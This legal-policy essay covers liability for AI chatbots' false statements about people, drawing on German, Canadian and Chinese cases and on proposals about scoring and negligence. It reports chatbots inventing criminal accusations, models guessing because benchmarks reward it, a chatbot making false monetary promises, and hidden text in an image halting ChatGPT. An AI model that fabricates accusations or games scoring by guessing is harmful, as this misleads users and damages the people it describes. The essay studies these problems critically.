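Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines in two earlier cases. In 2018, it held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them, because nobody could use the internet without search engines and because their operators have no contact with the pages' authors. The operators must act only when a specific complaint reveals an obvious violation. In a 2013 case about autocomplete, the court held that the suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google became liable only once it knew of a possible violation.

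LG München I found that AI Overviews go further than a list of links, which shows where information is, or autocomplete, which suggests a question, because an overview formulates an answer. People can also navigate the internet without overviews, since the ordinary links still appear underneath.

Google also argued that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a person who makes a statement is not excused just because others can disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overviews made sense by themselves and contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

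### Who has to prove what

German law puts the burden of proof on the speaker for factual claims that seriously damage a reputation. Google therefore had to prove the claims about the publishers, such as that they had demanded payment from customers who had already paid. It cited negative reviews on rating sites, but LG München I held that reviews by unknown users did not prove the claims, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the reviews.

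This rule makes hallucinations almost impossible to defend, because a company has no evidence for something its model invented. A company can also lose a case over a true statement, such as a well-founded accusation its chatbot repeated, if it cannot prove the statement.

The court treated the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or unreasonable. It still prohibited the accusation because the facts behind it were false. It also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it, and in the court's view the overview mainly reflected Google's commercial activity rather than anybody's convictions.

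Two of the publishers' claims failed:

- They objected to the statement that they worked with a particular debt collection company. Working with a debt collector is not especially damaging, so the burden of proof stayed with the publishers, and their sworn statement did not address the point.
- They objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained this claim. Readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, but a court cannot prohibit an opinion that readers form.

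### Checking an answer against its sources

According to LG München I, Google could have checked the overviews against their source pages without contacting the authors. The court left open whether the duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by a German law firm, suggests that this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement it was.

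The comparison tests faithfulness to the pages, so it would have exposed the invented link between the publishers and the other firms, but not a mistake in the pages themselves. Automated checking is also unreliable, as the FACTS grounding test showed. A person investigating a single complaint can check much more reliably, because she knows which sentence to check.

A second court soon adopted this reasoning. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a case about AI Mode, the part of Google's search engine where users chat with an AI. When people searched for a doctor's name, AI Mode attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to him. The doctor complained on 28 August 2026, and Google replied that it would take no action. On 24 September, the Aachen Regional Court prohibited the statements. According to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, it did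 so without hearing Google first.

The Aachen court reasoned that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have discovered that the statements were false. This is a poor test because language models sometimes accept objections that are wrong. Someone who really had been convicted of a crime might be able to get the AI to withdraw a true statement about the conviction. The linked pages, or a court record, are much better evidence.

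### Why a later fix was not enough

By the time of the Munich hearing, the disputed overviews had disappeared, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition.

LG München I disagreed for two reasons. First, Google had not signed a formal undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims returned, which is how a defendant in Germany normally removes the presumption that it will repeat a violation. Second, even on Google's own account of its algorithms, nobody could rule out that the same statements would reappear. The variability of AI output therefore counted against Google, though a company might cite it to show that an error was a one-off.

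### How far the ruling reaches

The Munich judgment grants interim relief, which courts decide on quickly using evidence such as sworn statements, and a full trial could end differently. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and no appeal decision appears to have been published. Germany's Federal Court of Justice does not hear appeals in interim proceedings, so it could settle the question only in an ordinary lawsuit.

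Other German courts have dealt with related disputes, but only some of these cases concerned reputation.

| Court | Disputed output | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | Description of a surgical procedure | Competition law | Google won |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Grok's claim that taxes funded a campaign group | Reputation | Court prohibited the claim |
| Munich, May 2026 | Accusations of scams | Reputation | Court prohibited most of the claims |
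| Berlin, June 2026 | Lists of cheaper imitations of branded perfumes | Trade marks and unfair competition | Google won |
| Aachen, September 2026 | Another man's conviction | Reputation | Court prohibited the claims |

In Frankfurt, a group of doctors sued Google over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that they relied on antitrust law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, because they feared losing visitors to their websites. The court found the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, but thought an objectively incorrect overview might unlawfully obstruct other businesses. Because the doctors relied on competition rules, the case offers little guidance on defamation, but it shows that a court may judge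 a sentence by its context, where a benchmark might mark it wrong.

The Hamburg order concerned xAI's chatbot Grok, which posts answers publicly on the social network X. One answer falsely stated that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxes. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it on Grok's account. That reasoning is easier to accept for a public post than for an answer in a private conversation.

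The outcomes in Berlin and Munich are compatible, although the courts described Google's control over its AI very differently. LG Berlin II (2026) found that Google did not control the content of its AI texts and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's information. But the court was applying a trade mark rule, under which a company uses a brand only if the brand forms part of its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that the perfume texts largely matched the search results, whereas the Munich overviews contained invented information.

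None of these rulings settles who is responsible when one company trains the model and another runs the chatbot. Google did both, whereas a clinic that licenses a chatbot offers it to the public but has no influence over the model's training, so only part of the Munich reasoning applies to it. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, has published a judgment in a suit over statements by the chatbot on a beauty clinic's website. The court allowed a further appeal, so the Federal Court of Justice may get to address the question.

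### Canada and China

The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google after an AI Overview confused him with another man and described him as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled his concert in December 2025 because of the claim, and later apologised to him. No judgment in *MacIsaac v. Google* appears to have been published.

Canadian defamation law outside Quebec is favourable to claimants. A claimant must show that the defendant communicated words about him to someone else and that the words would lower his reputation. Courts then presume that the words were false and caused harm, and he does not have to prove negligence. The defendant's care matters mainly in the defence of responsible communication on matters of public interest, which the Supreme Court of Canada recognised in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009). The defendant must show that it tried diligently to verify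 the allegation, which would be hard for a company whose chatbot generated the claim without any check. Google could still dispute that it was the publisher, and whose statement it was would then matter as much as in Munich.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a different approach in a case that was not about defamation. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the promise did not bind the company. It also classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. The company had displayed warnings and used common techniques to improve reliability, such as retrieving documents before answering, and the court dismissed the claim.

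In the Hangzhou case, the court did not automatically treat the chatbot's words as the company's own, and a wrong answer did not by itself breach any duty. The court expected stricter control of content that the law prohibits, so its lenient standard for ordinary errors may not extend to a false accusation of crime. The user who sued was also the reader of the answer rather than the person it described.

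### Whether a general chatbot could operate under this rule

Google argued at the Munich hearing that liability for every AI statement would make it impossible to use AI in search engines. LG München I replied that Google had not supported this claim. The firm Grünecker develops the objection, arguing that AI systems generate each answer afresh from a user's prompt and outside information, so treating every answer as the company's own could greatly increase its liability and encourage excessive restrictions. Grünecker also notes that an EU code of practice on AI-generated content relies on transparency and risk management and does not treat a provider as the author of every output.

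The argument from the code is weak because the code was not written to settle defamation claims, and the AI Act expressly leaves other legal remedies intact. The practical objection is more serious, but its force depends on when the duty to check begins. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day, of which 1,000 contain damaging errors and 50 lead to complaints. If a person had to spend one minute checking each answer before the user saw it, the company would need about 20,800 people working eight-hour days. If the duty began only when someone complained, three or four people could handle the complaints at half an hour each.

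A duty that begins with a complaint is therefore workable, and in both the Munich and Aachen cases the company had already received one. But the Munich court also held Google directly responsible for its own statements, which in principle includes an answer given before any complaint. An injunction over that answer would be a fairly mild remedy, because it requires the company only to stop, while compensation under German law generally requires intent or negligence. Claimants also have a reason to complain before they sue, because if they don't and the company gives in at once, they may have to pay the costs.

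One of the Munich court's replies, that Google can switch off AI Overviews and still have a search engine, does not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot company that stops generating answers has no product left. A later court might give chatbots more protection than overviews for this reason. It would then have to address the gap in remedies, which is at least as large when a chatbot answers from memory, because there may be no outside author to sue.

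### What a court can measure, and what a company has to prevent

The Munich court compared individual sentences with the evidence and did not need an error rate, so Google could not have defended itself by showing that 99.9% of its overviews were correct. The claimant must prove what the AI wrote, even though the text may have changed since. In Munich, emails with copies of the overviews and a printout of the results page were enough. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots with the search term, date and time.

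Compliance with the injunction is harder to measure. German courts generally apply such orders to any statement with the same essential content, so a paraphrase can be a violation. As with corrections under data protection law, tests can only put an upper limit on the risk. Even after 3,000 clean test searches, the accusation could still appear in up to 0.1% of searches. At that rate, if people search for the publisher 2,000 times a year, the chance of at least one repetition is about 86%. Switching off overviews for the publisher's name would be much safer than relying on a retrained model.

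If the model repeated the statement, the company would not automatically be fined, because German courts require fault before they punish a breach of an injunction. The company's care therefore matters, but only at the enforcement stage. It would have a reasonable defence if it had installed a filter and tested it on many wordings, but not if it had only waited for the model to improve.

### Anna Berg under these laws

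If Anna Berg lived in Germany, the doctor's case in Aachen would be a close precedent. Whether a court convicted her of fraud is a provable fact, and the accusation is damaging enough that the company would have to prove it, which it could not do. Its low error rate would be no defence. Unlike the Munich overviews in the publishers' case, which contained no hint of unreliability, the company's product displayed a warning on screen. But a general notice would probably not outweigh a flat statement that she had a conviction.

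Under the Munich reasoning, she could seek an injunction over the first answer, though the company might argue that its duty to check began only with her complaint on day 10. The answer on day 20 largely removes that argument. It also shows a real danger of repetition, even if only Berg saw it. The ten days of inaction would matter most for compensation, which would depend on fault.

If the chatbot had accurately summarised a newspaper article that wrongly reported a conviction, the company could argue that it was only passing on someone else's statement. Berg could also sue the newspaper. But the company would have to stop repeating the accusation once it knew the article was wrong, because the accusation would be false even though it matched the source.

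In most of Canada, she would have to show that someone else had read the accusation and that the company counted as its publisher, but not that the accusation was false or that the company was careless. In China, a court that applied the Hangzhou approach would ask what precautions the company had taken, and her best evidence would be its failure to act after her complaint.

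## What these rules reward developers for doing

The Munich injunction left Google to choose how to stop the false claims about the publishers. Switching off overviews for searches of their names is the cheapest and safest choice, but it also deprives users of correct information. Other accuracy rules leave developers similar choices. Most of these rules reward steps that a court or regulator can easily see, such as a warning or a block, and few give developers any credit for answering correctly.

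### When guessing pays

The way developers train a model affects how often it guesses, and they train with test scores in mind. Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student in an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong or blank answer earns none, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point, while answering "I don't know" gains nothing.

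They propose a penalty that makes guessing worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence, *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, *p*, exceeds the threshold, *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With *t* = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so the model should always guess.

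Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two small models show the effect. According to Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions under four rules.

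| Scoring rule | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count right answers only | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| Right minus three times wrong | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| Subtract wrong answers only | −75 | −26 | 0 |

The older model wins only under the first rule, and a penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse that result. The silent model wins under the other three because these questions were too hard for either small model. On easier questions, a good model would beat the silent model under the second and third rules, but no model could beat it under the fourth.

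A company that declared accuracy over all questions under the AI Act would be using the first rule and have a reason to make its model guess. Defamation law resembles the last rule because a false accusation can lead to a lawsuit, while correct answers about other people give the developer no credit in court, so a refusal is always the safest output.

Developers also earn money from useful answers, which encourages them to answer. Suppose a right answer brings in revenue *v*, a wrong one costs an average of *L* in legal liability, and *p* is the probability that the answer is right. Answering pays if *pv* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *L*/(*v* + *L*). If a right answer earns one cent and a wrong one costs 99 cents, the developer should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. If a wrong answer costs nothing, it should always answer. In principle, liability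 can therefore require more confidence for an accusation of crime than for a football result, which a general benchmark cannot do. This works only if *L* reflects the real harm, and *L* is too low if most people never learn what a chatbot tells others about them.

Scoring models on accuracy can also discourage improvements. When Kalai and colleagues added the double-answer check to four leading models, it reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro's from 71% to 61%. A developer competing on accuracy would have rejected the change. When the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, with the equivalent of a one-point penalty, the same check raised all four scores. They acknowledge that real users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be.

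Recent models suggest that developers respond to how tests are scored. Live in the Future reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience, although it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the questions it did not get right. Later in the year, that share was 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. No law required this drop. The testing firm's main score penalises wrong answers, which may have encouraged the drop, but customers tired of invented answers may have mattered just as much.

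### Warnings in place of fewer errors

Displaying a warning takes almost no effort, while halving an error rate may take months of research. In *Walters*, the court counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour when deciding both whether the reader would believe the answer and whether OpenAI had been careless.

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that this ruling sets the right incentives because companies will warn users and invest in reducing errors, and journalists will verify what a chatbot tells them. The argument is convincing for journalists, who can be sued for what they print, but weaker for developers, because the court accepted an expert's unrebutted description of OpenAI's efforts and did not ask how far errors had fallen. Eric Goldman's blog reads the decision as implying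 that a company which takes steps against hallucination can never have actual malice. If other courts agree, a developer will need a programme for reducing errors but will not necessarily have to show that it works.

Developers have adopted warnings. ICLE, a US research centre for law and economics, collected six companies' terms for its 2026 comments to the FTC, and all six warn that output may be inaccurate. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on an answer without independently confirming it, and xAI tells Grok's users to do their own research. These terms bind users at most. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out in *Large Libel Models* that such disclaimers cannot waive liability for defamation, because the person defamed never agreed to them.

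However, warnings inside the answers have become rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

| Year of model | Answers with a disclaimer |
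|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included no disclaimers. Across all years, 2.5% of answers on medication safety included disclaimers, compared with 12.6% of answers on mental health, although a wrong answer about mixing two drugs can kill someone.

The trend is clear, but its size is uncertain. The 2022 figure comes entirely from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 figure comes from another, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and they used the developers' programming interfaces, which omit the notices shown in the consumer apps. They report that the disclaimer rate on medical images fell to 1.05% in 2025, but their figures for that year's four models average about 10%. On images, the more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64).

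These findings count against the prediction that fear of liability leads companies to fill answers with warnings. A likely explanation is that a standing notice and a clause in the terms of use give a company most of the legal protection it can get, while a warning in every answer annoys users. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the companies do not publish their reasons. If this explanation is right, the law has rewarded the warnings that people are least likely to read. Italy's agreement with DeepSeek corrects for this by requiring notices inside answers on medicine, law and finance.

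### Blocking a name

When one person complains, the cheapest reliable response is to stop the chatbot from discussing that person. OpenAI appears to have done this since 2023. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue if the company did not act within 28 days. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

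By late 2024, users had found several names that ended a ChatGPT conversation whenever they appeared. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* confirmed this by testing the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had earlier invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Turley had written about it publicly but had not sued, and he said OpenAI had never contacted him.

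OpenAI did not explain the list to Ars Technica, so the link to legal threats is an inference from the timing and from who was on it. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* also interprets the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. The inference is strong for Hood and weaker for Zittrain, who had no known complaint. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI at the time, but his name did not trigger the filter, so a lawsuit did not automatically lead to a block.

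Blocking a name mostly harms people other than the company and the person who complained. One blocked name, David Mayer, is probably shared by hundreds of people, and OpenAI later admitted that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Blocks also give people a way to stop the chatbot deliberately. The engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Someone could also put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading the page.

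The filter also applied only to ChatGPT. Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still get answers about these people. A complaint to the company that runs one product may therefore leave every other product built on the model unchanged.

### Withdrawing a model and narrowing its purpose

Google's Gemma is a small model whose weights anyone can download. When someone asked it whether Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, it fabricated an allegation with links to fake news articles, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). On 31 October 2025, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. VentureBeat reported that Google kept the model available through its programming interface.

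Google defended itself by telling Fortune (2025) that Gemma was not "meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use". The senator replied that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications that Google does not control. She added that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent the allegation when asked the same question, which in her view proved that Google could have prevented Gemma from doing so.

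One question is weak evidence about Gemini, particularly after a public scandal over the same question. But her point about the withdrawal is sound. The withdrawal removed the model from the place where a senator or journalist was most likely to try it, and did nothing about the copies. It also took away a convenient way for legitimate developers to test the model.

The AI Act gives companies a similar reason to define a product's purpose narrowly. A chatbot provider that writes a sentence forbidding high-risk uses may not have to help customers who use the chatbot that way anyway. The rules do not apply yet, so nobody can observe how providers respond. But companies already write such limits for other reasons. Google, for example, tells Gemini's users not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice.

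A narrow purpose can make a product safer if the company builds it in. A mortgage chatbot that declines questions about criminal records will defame fewer people. Stating the purpose only in the terms of use doesn't change how the product behaves, and it may contradict what the company advertises, as Florida alleges of OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for managing health. A regulator can check whether the limit is built in by asking the product 200 questions outside its stated purpose and counting how many it answers.

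### Easy metrics, low levels and silence

A provider that must declare an accuracy level can make the duty easier by choosing a flattering metric or by declaring a lower level than it expects to achieve. The screening tool's provider chose a flattering metric when it declared 98.9% accuracy, although most of the people the tool flagged had no conviction.

Understating accuracy is partly prudent. Suppose a hiring tool reads 95% of qualifications correctly and a regulator tests it on a random 1,000. Chance alone will put the result below 95% about half the time. If the provider declares 93%, the result will fall below the declared level only about 1 time in 500. The provider therefore loses nothing legally by understating. A dishonest provider could declare 85% and let the tool get worse for years.

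Customers are the main check on low accuracy declarations, since an employer comparing two tools will prefer one with a declared accuracy of 95% to one with a lower figure. This works only if both providers use the same metric and the employer reads the instructions. A common test method in the coming European standards would therefore do more to prevent low declarations than a larger fine would.

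Where declaring an accuracy level is optional, many companies make no precise claim and so have nothing to substantiate. ICLE found that none of the major providers it examined promises perfect accuracy, and it warns that an overbroad view of deception could lead companies to tell consumers even less. That possibility is a real drawback of the FTC's proposal, which treats general slogans as implied promises of accuracy. If a company faces the same risk whether or not it publishes a hallucination rate, publishing one gives its opponents something extra to attack.

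Companies still publish some accuracy figures. OpenAI published the error rates of the two small models described above, including the 75%, and developers regularly report factuality scores when they release a model. Competition for business customers evidently outweighs the legal risk of publishing figures that look good or are improving. It gives developers no such reason to publish accuracy figures on private people, which are harder to produce and would probably look worse.

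### Knowing about an error

Because US defamation law punishes a company for what its staff knew, a company has an incentive to handle complaints quickly, so that nobody can prove it knowingly let a falsehood continue. It also has an opposite incentive to know as little as possible. It might test its model only on famous people, send complaints to an address that nobody reads, or require a form that asks for details the complainant no longer has.

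The evidence is mixed. OpenAI did not test how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people, and Google turned away an emailed complaint in the Munich case. Neither fact shows a strategy, because a young company may not have thought of the test and a large company needs some system for sorting mail. But OpenAI apparently blocked Turley's name without receiving any formal demand, which suggests that someone there acted on news reports.

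Courts can limit the reward for ignorance. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the US Supreme Court treated a newspaper's deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. A negligence standard goes further, because a developer can be liable for failing to check when a careful developer would have. The Munich court's reasoning removes most of the advantage of not knowing, because an injunction over a company's own statement does not depend on what the company knew.

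Laws can also punish companies for testing. If a developer finds that its model invents convictions in 1 of every 5,000 answers about private people, the test record becomes the best evidence against it in a later lawsuit, while a rival that never ran the test has no such record. A court could correct for this by treating the lack of testing as a failure of care, as the Canadian regulators did under privacy law.

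### Checking answers against sources

The Munich court's approach rewards a more useful response, comparing answers with the pages they cite. A search company that does this routinely will also correct errors that nobody has complained about.

The rules also give developers an incentive to make chatbots quote more and reason less, even where a careful synthesis of several sources would serve the reader better. A company is safest when its chatbot stays close to someone else's words, because a claimant can then sue the original writer, and in the United States Section 230 may protect a verbatim quotation.

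Checking sources does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing reliable, a test that counts only right answers still rewards the model for making something up. A developer that checks sources therefore also needs a rule for when it finds no reliable ones, and for accusations of crime the obvious rule is that the model should abstain.

### Negligence and strict liability

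Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, while under strict liability it pays for all the harm its model's false statements cause. The standard economic analysis of accidents shows that both rules can lead a company to take the same precautions, but they differ in who bears the remaining harm and how much of the activity continues.

The chatbot in the earlier *Carroll Towing* calculation does $2 million of harm a year by inventing crimes, and a filter costing $500,000 would prevent $1.8 million of it. Without the filter, the company pays $2 million under either strict liability or negligence. With it, the company pays $500,000 under negligence, and another $200,000 in compensation under strict liability. The company therefore installs the filter under either rule, but under negligence people like Anna Berg bear the remaining $200,000 of harm.

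Strict liability better encourages precautions that a court cannot see. Suppose a change to the training process would cost $50,000 and halve the remaining harm, saving $100,000. A strictly liable company makes the change because it saves money. Under negligence, the company gains nothing from it unless a plaintiff discovers that the change was possible and persuades a court that a reasonable developer would have made it. Walters's failure to identify even one precaution shows how hard this is for a plaintiff.

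The drawback of strict liability is the loss of useful answers. Suppose the company earns $600,000 a year from questions about private people, while the answers are worth $3 million to users who check a tradesman's licence or find an old colleague. Under strict liability, the service costs $700,000 to run, so the company shuts it down, even though the loss to users is far greater than the harm the service did. Under negligence, it costs $500,000 and continues. But if the answers were worth only the $600,000 that users pay, the service would still continue under negligence, even though its total costs would exceed its benefits.

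In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh calls the value of a tentative first answer perhaps the strongest argument for exempting AI companies from libel law altogether. It is a good argument against full strict liability, but it does not justify an exemption. A first answer about the causes of inflation is useful even if partly wrong, because the reader can look further. An invented claim that an accountant has a conviction gives a client nothing useful, and many clients will choose another accountant without checking it.

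Negligence also needs a standard that the largest company does not set for itself. As Goldman notes, smaller developers without OpenAI's resources must be able to meet it too. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh suggests an analogy with defective product design, where courts commonly ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, whatever competitors were doing. Under that test, a plaintiff could compare ChatGPT with a version that searches for a source before stating that someone committed a crime.

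German law mixes the two approaches by usually requiring fault for compensation but not for an injunction. The injured person can get the error corrected, which matters most, and the developer does not have to budget for damages for every unforeseeable error. The cost of complying with an injunction can still push the developer towards blocking outputs.

### A standard against negligent falsehoods

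Several researchers have proposed rules meant to reward truthfulness itself. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that current AI systems "should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false". The test applies to the statement, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended, what the model believed or whether anyone suffered a loss. The standard rises as models improve because it depends on what current systems should be able to recognise.

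The proposed standard requires truth rather than honesty, partly to close a loophole. If a rule required only that a model state what it believes, training could produce a model that believed profitable falsehoods. The proposal calls for one kind of body to judge challenged statements and another to certify whole systems before and after release. Either industry or government could set these up.

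In Berg's case, an examiner could ask several current models to estimate, based on the information they have, how likely it is that a court convicted her. If most of the estimates are below 5%, the unqualified accusation was a negligent falsehood from the start, whether or not anyone at the company had heard of her. This test would provide what was most lacking in *Walters*, where the plaintiff had no standard to compare ChatGPT against. A developer could run the same check automatically before showing an answer.

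The most serious objection, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is that somebody has to decide what is true. A government could use the judging body for propaganda or censorship, or the body could keep enforcing a view after the evidence had changed. The FTC's proposal, which associates inaccuracy with one side's political ideas, shows that this fear is realistic. The United States also has a constitutional barrier, because the Supreme Court refused in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) to treat false statements in general as unprotected speech.

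They reply that the body should target only egregious untruths, let AI systems propose unconventional theories, and avoid binding the judges too closely to past decisions. This is persuasive for court records and birthdays, where the body would seldom have to settle a real dispute, but much less so for history or economics. The constitutional problem is smaller if private certifiers apply the standard and customers choose whether to demand it. But the standard still gives no credit for useful answers, so a certifier would also need to measure how often a system abstains.

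### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) discuss errors that defamation law does not cover. They use the term "careless speech" for confident answers that contain subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. Each answer may do little harm, but together they could degrade what a society knows. No single reader loses enough to sue, so *L* in the earlier formula is close to zero and developers have little legal reason to prevent such errors.

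In a summary by the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter argues that current incentives favour "reducing the liability of developers and operators" and maximising profit over truthfulness. Wachter and colleagues reviewed EU law and found only limited truth duties for particular sectors. They propose a legal truth duty for providers of both narrow and general-purpose language models, drawing on the duties of scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians, and on the German autocomplete case.

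A duty to tell the truth is hard to apply to a product that answers questions on almost any subject. A court could easily find that a chatbot got a date wrong, but it would struggle to decide whether a summary of a civil war was truthful. If the fine for an error were high, developers would be safest refusing such questions, and users might turn to worse sources.

Rules could give developers duties about method, like those of librarians and scientists. A librarian does not guarantee that every book is right, and a scientist can publish an honest mistake, but both are expected to cite sources, state uncertainty and correct errors. The Oxford summary mentions fact-checking and confidence scores as features that developers could build into outputs. Such duties would reward work that a regulator can inspect without ruling on disputed claims about the civil war. They would need one outcome measure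 to prevent superficial compliance, such as a test of whether confidence scores match how often the model answers closed questions correctly.

### Notice and blocking

The most modest proposal would use existing US law. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh tentatively argues that a company may have actual malice if it refuses to act after being told that its software is producing a specific falsehood. In practice, companies would have to let people report false claims and then block those claims. They could do this at low cost, so handling complaints well would become their cheapest defence.

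People who want true information to disappear can abuse a system like this. Checking a report takes longer than blocking, which takes seconds and rarely loses the company a customer. A man with a real fraud conviction could therefore get the same result as Anna Berg by sending the same letter. ChatGPT's name filters suggest that a company may also block far more than the false claim.

The James Madison Institute, a US think tank, has proposed conditions that would reduce the problem. The statement would have to be a factual claim that nobody can trace to an existing source and that the user neither asked for nor supplied. The complainant would have to give the exact prompt and output. A company could then reject the convicted man's letter, since a court record supports the claim. Lawmakers could also require a block to cover the claim rather than the name wherever technically possible.

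This proposal can reasonably require the exact prompt and output as evidence, but it should not limit the company's duty to that output, because blocking only the reported sentence would do almost nothing. Berg's notice on day 10 should therefore cover any claim that a court convicted her of fraud. Even then, the proposal would give her no remedy for the answer on day 1, and people who never discover a chatbot's false statements about them could not send a notice.
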